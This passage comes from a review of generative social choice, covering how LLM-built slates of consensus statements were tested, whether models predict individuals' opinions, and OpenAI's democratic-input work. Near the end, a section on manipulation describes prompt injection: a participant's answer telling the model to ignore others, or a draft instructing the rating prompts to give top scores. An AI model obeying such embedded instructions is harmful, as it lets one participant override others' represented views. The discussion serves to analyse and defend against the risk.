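The researchers tried to avoid favouring PROSE. For the two direct prompts, they matched people to statements optimally according to the scoring prompt, while PROSE had to keep its own matching. The better matching would typically have raised PROSE's mean by about 15%. However, the search for violations helped PROSE, because it covered 100 drafts per dataset that PROSE had written and could have put on its own slate. Statements from other sources might have revealed more violations. Because a single violation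 breaks cBJR, none of PROSE's four slates satisfied the rule exactly by these scores.

Boehmer and colleagues checked both prompts against real votes, using the 51 people in the full Bowling Green discussion who had cast at least five upvotes and five downvotes on other people's comments. For 84% of them, each prompt gave a higher average score to five comments they had upvoted than to five they had downvoted. This is easier than predicting single votes, because averaging over five comments cancels out many errors. Across people, the gaps between the two averages had a correlation of only 0.13 between the two prompts. Boehmer and colleagues take this as evidence that the scoring prompt is independent of PROSE's own predictor. But two good measures of how strongly people feel should agree more than that, so at least one of the prompts is probably a poor measure.

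The slates are rather repetitive. One birth control slate has 14 statements, including two that say the pill works well once the initial side effects "settle down" or "subside", and one that just says "Disappointing." Boehmer and colleagues trace this to the order in which the process works. A long statement with broad support often falls just short of the number of supporters it needs at a high rating level. The process then adds a short statement for a few of those supporters and removes them from the pool. When it moves to a lower rating level, the long statement has lost too many supporters to be added.

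PROSE also takes a lot of time and input for such small groups. Each slate took 31 to 65 minutes and 9.6 to 25.4 million input tokens. The version with five statements of any length took 7 to 12 minutes and about a fifth as many tokens.

### Writing a statement token by token

In both systems, GPT-4o writes complete drafts and the algorithm can only choose among them. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, apply the fairness rule to every token instead. They prompt a model separately with each participant's opinion and use the probability it gives to the next token to measure how well that token suits the participant. A search then extends several partial texts and keeps the four that are best for the least satisfied participant.

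Blair and Larson compared methods by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability, and scored each statement by its perplexity for the participant it suited least. On three issues from the Habermas machine's data, the search's statements averaged 2.87, compared with 6.35 for the best of four ordinary drafts and 15.69 for the original Habermas machine. However, the search had optimised this measure, and the Habermas machine's statements came from a different model. Blair and Larson also prove that a method that draws a statement at random, with carefully chosen probabilities, is fair in the sense that no coalition could do better with its proportional share of the probability. They have no such guarantee for the single statement that the search finds.

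### Can models predict what individuals think?

All these methods rely on a model's judgement of what a particular person would accept. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) says that several uses of AI, including generative social choice, rely too heavily on this ability, which Flechtner calls "weak, especially on contested topics".

Flechtner's main evidence comes from 1,980 simulated runs on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. In 1,320 of them, five copies of one model, or a mix of models, discussed a topic and filled in a questionnaire before and after. In the other 660, they filled in the questionnaire twice without a discussion, for comparison. The models included GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025. An index measured whether participants who shared the same concerns also favoured the same policies. This index rose by about 0.099 in human assemblies but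 by only 0.029 among the models, and it fell on some ethically contested topics. At the start, the models' opinions were about a third as diverse as people's. Flechtner also cites a study by Kreia Umbelino and Veri (2025), in which 54 models scored an average of 0.18 on the same index and 526 people scored 0.34.

None of these models had to predict a particular person's rating from that person's own words. In a small pilot, models played characters based on clusters of real survey answers, but Flechtner measured how the characters' opinions changed in discussion, not whether they matched those of real people. The 86.7% result comes from a direct test of prediction on abortion, a highly contested topic, so Flechtner's evidence doesn't refute it. That evidence is a better argument against replacing participants with simulated ones, as simulation-augmented generation does.

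Studies of "digital twins", models that answer new questions on behalf of a specific person, are a more serious challenge. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, economic preferences and other subjects. They then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes and compared the twins' answers with the real people's. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average error, with the error expressed as a fraction of the scale's length. The twins scored 0.748, a model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

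On this measure, the abortion predictor's error of 0.93 points corresponds to 0.845. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) found a similar error of 0.97 on a seven-point scale for a digital twin of crowd workers, but only for about half of the answers, those in which the model was most confident. A small average error is hard to interpret without a baseline, as the score for random answers shows.

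The correlation between twins' and people's answers is more informative. For a given question, Peng and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.20 across people. If the answers followed a normal distribution, the twins would put about 56% of pairs of people in the right order, far below the 83.3% for people who rated the same abortion statement. Peng and colleagues note that an earlier study found much higher correlations, but it compared each person's answers across different questions. A twin can do well on that comparison just by giving high numbers on the questions that most people answer with high numbers.

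The most likely reason for the gap is that the abortion predictor was given what people wrote about abortion, while the twins had to infer opinions from answers on other subjects. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) supports this explanation. In that study, GPT models predicted fans' overall ratings of an event, from 0 to 10, based on what the fans had written about it. When the text was clearly positive, all capable models came within one point for 83% to 86% of fans. The type of text affected accuracy more than twenty times as much as the choice of prompt or model. Earlier work on the same data had shown that most large errors were underestimates for fans who complained about things like parking but had enjoyed themselves overall. A better model can't correct such errors if the text leaves out the fan's overall opinion.

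However, a model may predict poorly even from text on the right topic. Blair and Larson tested their own measure on abortion opinions and ratings from 42 participants in Fish and colleagues' survey data. They used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to calculate the probability of each statement as a paraphrase of the participant's opinion. These probabilities correlated fairly weakly with the actual ratings, although the correlation rose as the model was given more of the opinion.

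Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement*, rebuilt 12 behavioural studies and added one on how supporters of the two US parties think the other side sees them, a topic where party membership should make prediction easier. The digital twins could reproduce average results but revealed little about which individuals differed from the average. Newer models and richer information improved some results, but not reliably enough to reduce the number of people a study needs.

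A model that predicts only the averages correctly may still find a popular statement for the slate in the first round. But it will then match the statement to the wrong people and remove them from the pool, so later statements will be written for the wrong group.

Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tested how well models predict individual choices and the overall popularity of policies in a doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*. The relevant chapter reprints a 2024 paper, so its models date from 2024 or earlier. In an online experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 people made 8,719 choices between pairs of policy proposals. Gudiño-Rosero trained six models on the choices of half the participants and had them predict those of the other half from personal details such as age, education and political orientation. The best model, LLaMA-2, was right 76.7% of the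 time, compared with 50% for guessing. The choices of a random 5% of participants explained about 30% of the variation in the proposals' overall popularity, and adding the models' predicted choices for more people raised this to about 75%.

All six models predicted choices more accurately for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and more accurately for college-educated people than for everyone else. If a rating predictor has the same bias, conservatives and people without a degree will more often be matched to statements that don't fit their views.

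## What two trials with human participants found

Fish and colleagues ran two trials, one on chatbot personalisation in 2023 and one on abortion in 2024, to test whether people would recognise their own views in a slate. High predicted ratings do not show this, so the trials collected real ones. In each trial, 100 US residents recruited online wrote down their opinions, and the process turned these into a slate of five statements. A fresh sample of 100 US residents then rated the statements. The researchers matched 20 of these raters to each statement, choosing the matching with the highest total rating. Monroe proposed the same objective in 1995 for assigning voters to elected representatives.

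The people whose opinions went into a slate did not rate it, so the trials measure how well a slate suits the wider population. They don't show whether the process satisfied BJR for its own participants or matched each of them to the right statement. On the other hand, the raters had no personal stake in the wording.

### Chatbot personalisation, 2023

OpenAI paid for the first trial. In its call for applications, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), the company asked teams to address one or more policy questions from a list it provided. Fish and colleagues chose the question of how far assistants such as ChatGPT should adapt to a user's tastes, and ran both surveys on 1 and 2 November 2023. The first 100 participants read some background information, considered three example scenarios and answered four open questions, including what rules they would impose on all chatbot companies. GPT-4 then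 wrote statements that each gave the most important rule for personalisation, a reason for it and an example.

Of the 100 raters, 75 said their assigned statement captured their full opinion "perfectly", 18 said "mostly", and 7 chose a lower level. Nobody rated another statement on the slate above their assigned one, so keeping the groups equal in size did not give anyone a worse match.

However, four of the five statements largely overlap. One is about user control over personalisation and data, one about a choice over whether the chatbot remembers anything, one about privacy and data security, and one about privacy and consent to data collection. The other is that chatbots should not give false or misleading information. None of the five rejects personalisation outright.

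The repetition surprised Fish and colleagues, who went back to the original answers. By their count, 61 of the first 100 participants had raised privacy and data security, 38 user control, and 72 at least one of these, although the researchers saw nothing in the introductory material that would have prompted either. Since 72% of the participants raised these topics, giving them four fifths of the slate looks about right.

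But people may mention something without considering it the most important rule. Truthfulness came up in 48 answers, 32 of which also mentioned privacy or control. Another 40 participants raised only privacy or control, 16 raised only truthfulness, and the 32 who raised both might have accepted either kind of statement. These numbers would fit a slate with two statements on truthfulness about as well as the actual slate. The ratings are better evidence against a second truthfulness statement. If truthfulness had deserved one, some raters matched to a privacy statement should have rated the truthfulness statement higher, and none did. However, the 75 who gave their matched statement the top rating could not have rated another one higher.

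The ratings also make a violation of BJR among the raters unlikely. A violation would require a coalition of 20 people who could all do better, and only 25 gave a rating below the top level. At least 13 of the 20 would have to come from the 18 who answered "mostly". Because BJR applies one threshold to the whole coalition, all 20 would then have to rate the same missing statement "perfectly".

### Abortion, 2024

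The second trial, in August 2024, used GPT-4o and ratings from 0 to 6. Fish and colleagues first removed submissions that were very careless or that a language model had apparently written. One submission contained the phrase "You've hit the Free plan limit for GPT-4o". A team member who could not see the answers then selected 100 people for each survey, balancing them by gender and voting behaviour.

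Three of the five statements on the slate say nearly the same thing, that abortion should be legal and a woman has the right to decide about her own body. They differ in emphasis, with one stressing that politics should stay out of a decision between a woman and her doctor, another stressing access for everyone, and the third adding freedom from society's judgement. The pro-life statement says abortion should be illegal in most cases because life starts at conception. The more moderate statement opposes abortion as a form of birth control, but accepts it when the mother's life is in danger, or early in pregnancy after rape or incest. It also calls for education to prevent unwanted pregnancies.

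To check the proportions, Fish and colleagues assigned each of the first 100 participants to the example statement they had rated highest, splitting anyone with a tie among their top-rated statements. Two pro-choice examples together received 59.7 participants. An example restricting abortion to certain circumstances received 17, a pro-life example 15, and one setting a limit after the first trimester 8.3. The slate's three pro-choice statements represent 60 people, so the proportions are close, but the roughly eight supporters of a first-trimester limit have no statement of their own.

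BJR permits this omission and practically requires the repetition. Each statement can represent only 20 people. With a single pro-choice statement on the slate, about 40 pro-choice participants would be assigned a statement they liked less, and 20 are enough for a valid complaint. Under plain JR, one pro-choice statement would be enough for all 60. Fish and colleagues even allow a slate to repeat the same statement, in case several groups think exactly alike.

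The eight supporters of a first-trimester limit are too few to object to the slate unless at least 12 others join them. Fish and colleagues consider this unlikely because people's ratings of that example correlated only weakly with their ratings of the others (at most 0.28). A longer slate would help small groups. With 13 places, eight people could claim one, but the pro-choice participants would then need at least seven. Someone who wants an overview with each position listed once will find such a slate repetitive. It is more useful to a reader who wants to know how many people hold each position and who knows that every statement represents an equal share of the participants.

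### Comparison with a slate written by GPT-4o

For the baseline slate, GPT-4o received the complete answers of all 100 participants and wrote five statements directly. Two are pro-choice, one would ban abortion except after rape or incest or when the mother's life is in danger, one would ban it in all cases, and one would allow it up to a point such as the first or second trimester. The same 100 people rated both slates, and the researchers matched them to each slate separately.

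| | Slate from the process | Baseline slate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of the assigned statement (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Raters represented "excellently" or "exceptionally" (5 or 6) | 84 | 78 |
| Raters represented less than "well" (below 3) | 1 | 3 |
| Largest coalition with a complaint | 5 | 9 |

The last row comes from a search for violations of BJR that used each slate's statements as challengers to the other slate. A violation would take a coalition of 20 people, so neither slate was close to a violation. The baseline's statement on time limits was one of the challengers, so at most five raters formed a coalition behind it. This is evidence that the missing position had too little support for a place on the slate.

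The process did better on every measure, but only by 0.16 points in the mean and six people in the top two levels. Another sample of 100 might reverse the result. The matching also raises the scores of both slates. Each rater gets the statement they liked best out of five, as far as the group sizes allow, so a slate can score well just by including the main positions. The researchers also matched people by their real ratings, so mistakes in the predicted ratings could not put anyone in the wrong group.

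The baseline was also weaker than it needed to be. Its prompt specified five different beliefs, each written so that as many people as possible would agree with it, but did not require proportional representation. Two pro-choice statements are too few to represent 60% of the participants. The baseline's statements were also shorter, averaging about 47 words compared with 60, which may have lowered their ratings because raters judged how well a statement captured their *full* opinion. The later PROSE experiments used a fairer prompt but no human raters.

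The coalition sizes are lower bounds because BJR covers every possible text, while the search tried only five challengers per slate. GPT-4o wrote all the challengers, and none was written to attract dissatisfied raters. The sample also skewed young, unlike the 2023 samples, which closely matched the census by age, sex and race. If older Americans are less supportive of legal abortion, three pro-choice statements may be too many for the country as a whole, although the balancing by voting behaviour should have limited this error.

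*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes another useful test for systems that take public input, which is to compare the result with what the system produces when it ignores that input. The abortion trial nearly allows this comparison, because GPT-4o wrote the five example statements from almost the same prompt as the baseline, but without any participants' answers. However, the first 100 participants rated the examples, while the slates were rated by the fresh 100, who had not just spent half an hour describing their views.

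### Bias, manipulation and legitimacy

Good ratings from a sample are not enough to show that a public body should rely on such a slate. Boehmer and colleagues say designers must address the risks of biased models, manipulation by participants, and opaque outputs before any real use.

A biased model may overestimate the support for some viewpoints or write too many statements for them. In 2023, Fish and colleagues predicted ratings with the base version of GPT-4, which had not been trained on human feedback. They chose it partly because Santurkar and colleagues had found that models with such training were more biased towards the opinions of certain groups. For the 2024 trial they switched to GPT-4o, which has had this training. The count of favourite example statements, which relies on participants' own ratings, suggests that the abortion slate was not badly skewed, though GPT-4o also wrote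 the examples.

Someone could manipulate the system through prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in text that the model should treat as data. For example, a participant might end an answer with an order to ignore everyone else's opinions. The 2024 system has some protection against this because it predicts each person's rating from that person's own answers, so a manipulated draft would still need high predicted ratings from about 20 people to win a place. But the prompts that predict a draft's ratings also include the draft itself. If an attacker could make GPT-4o write a draft containing an instruction to give the top rating, that instruction would reach all the predictions. Human readers would probably notice such an odd statement, but they might miss a subtler one.

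Nobody can fully explain why the model wrote a particular sentence, although anyone can check the voting algorithm. Blair and Larson describe their token-by-token method as "more granular and verifiable" than "high-level prompting". An auditor could retrace each step, but the steps rely on a model's probabilities, which agreed only weakly with people's ratings of the abortion statements.

Participants in the two trials filled in surveys alone, and nobody had to answer an opposing argument. The slates therefore record the opinions people brought with them, which may differ from what they would think after a discussion. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) describes generative social choice as the most rigorous exploration of how models can write options with wider support, but notes that participants engage with one another only asynchronously, while a related project by Konya and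 colleagues used live deliberation.

Fish and colleagues respond to worries about the model by proposing to "trust, but verify". Participants would write their own statements, and a vote would set these against the slate. This check is useful because it does not depend on the model whose errors it is meant to catch. If GPT-4o had written only one pro-choice statement, any participant could have supplied another, and the people left without one could have shown by their votes that the slate broke BJR. There is some evidence that the public would welcome such a step. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes a team that combined AI with steps such as expert editing or a final vote, and reports that the public still saw the process as trustworthy and legitimate.

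The check can prove that a slate fails, but it can't rule out a better statement that nobody submitted. Participants' own statements are also likely to be weak challengers, because people write them to describe their own position rather than to win over 19 others. Campaign groups with time to write statements for a coalition would provide a harder test.

Voting also takes a lot of work. If 100 people each submit a statement and rate all the others, they have to give 9,900 ratings. If each person rates only ten, a statement gets about ten ratings, and one supported by a fifth of the participants gets only about two favourable ones. The vote also doesn't protect groups smaller than 20. Only about 15 of the first 100 participants in the abortion trial liked the pro-life example best, so they couldn't have blocked a slate without any pro-life statement unless others had joined them.

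### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI gave grants of $100,000 to ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants. In its January 2024 report, OpenAI credits the generative social choice team with a method that shows the range of opinions while finding some common ground. The report also says that several teams found that opinions changed often, even from day to day, so a slate like the one from the chatbot trial may soon be out of date. Some teams also found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, which might help explain why no statement on the chatbot trial's slate opposed personalisation.

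The company announced a "Collective Alignment" team and promised pilots that would use the grant prototypes to steer its models. According to VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR?*, the team also approached social scientists involved in citizens' assemblies.

The public exercise that followed used a different method. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four chatbot answers to each of several prompts. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. Where the two disagreed, OpenAI drafted changes to the Model Spec and decided in internal reviews which ones to adopt. The account does not mention generative social choice. It concentrates on preferences that most participants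 shared, whereas a slate represents opposing views separately.

OpenAI did not ask the participants about the final proposals, and it concedes that a process with so many automated parts may not be legitimate enough. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in collective alignment. But developers remain in control, and Bachmann and colleagues wrote in 2026 that a small number of people still make many of the consequential choices in AI development.
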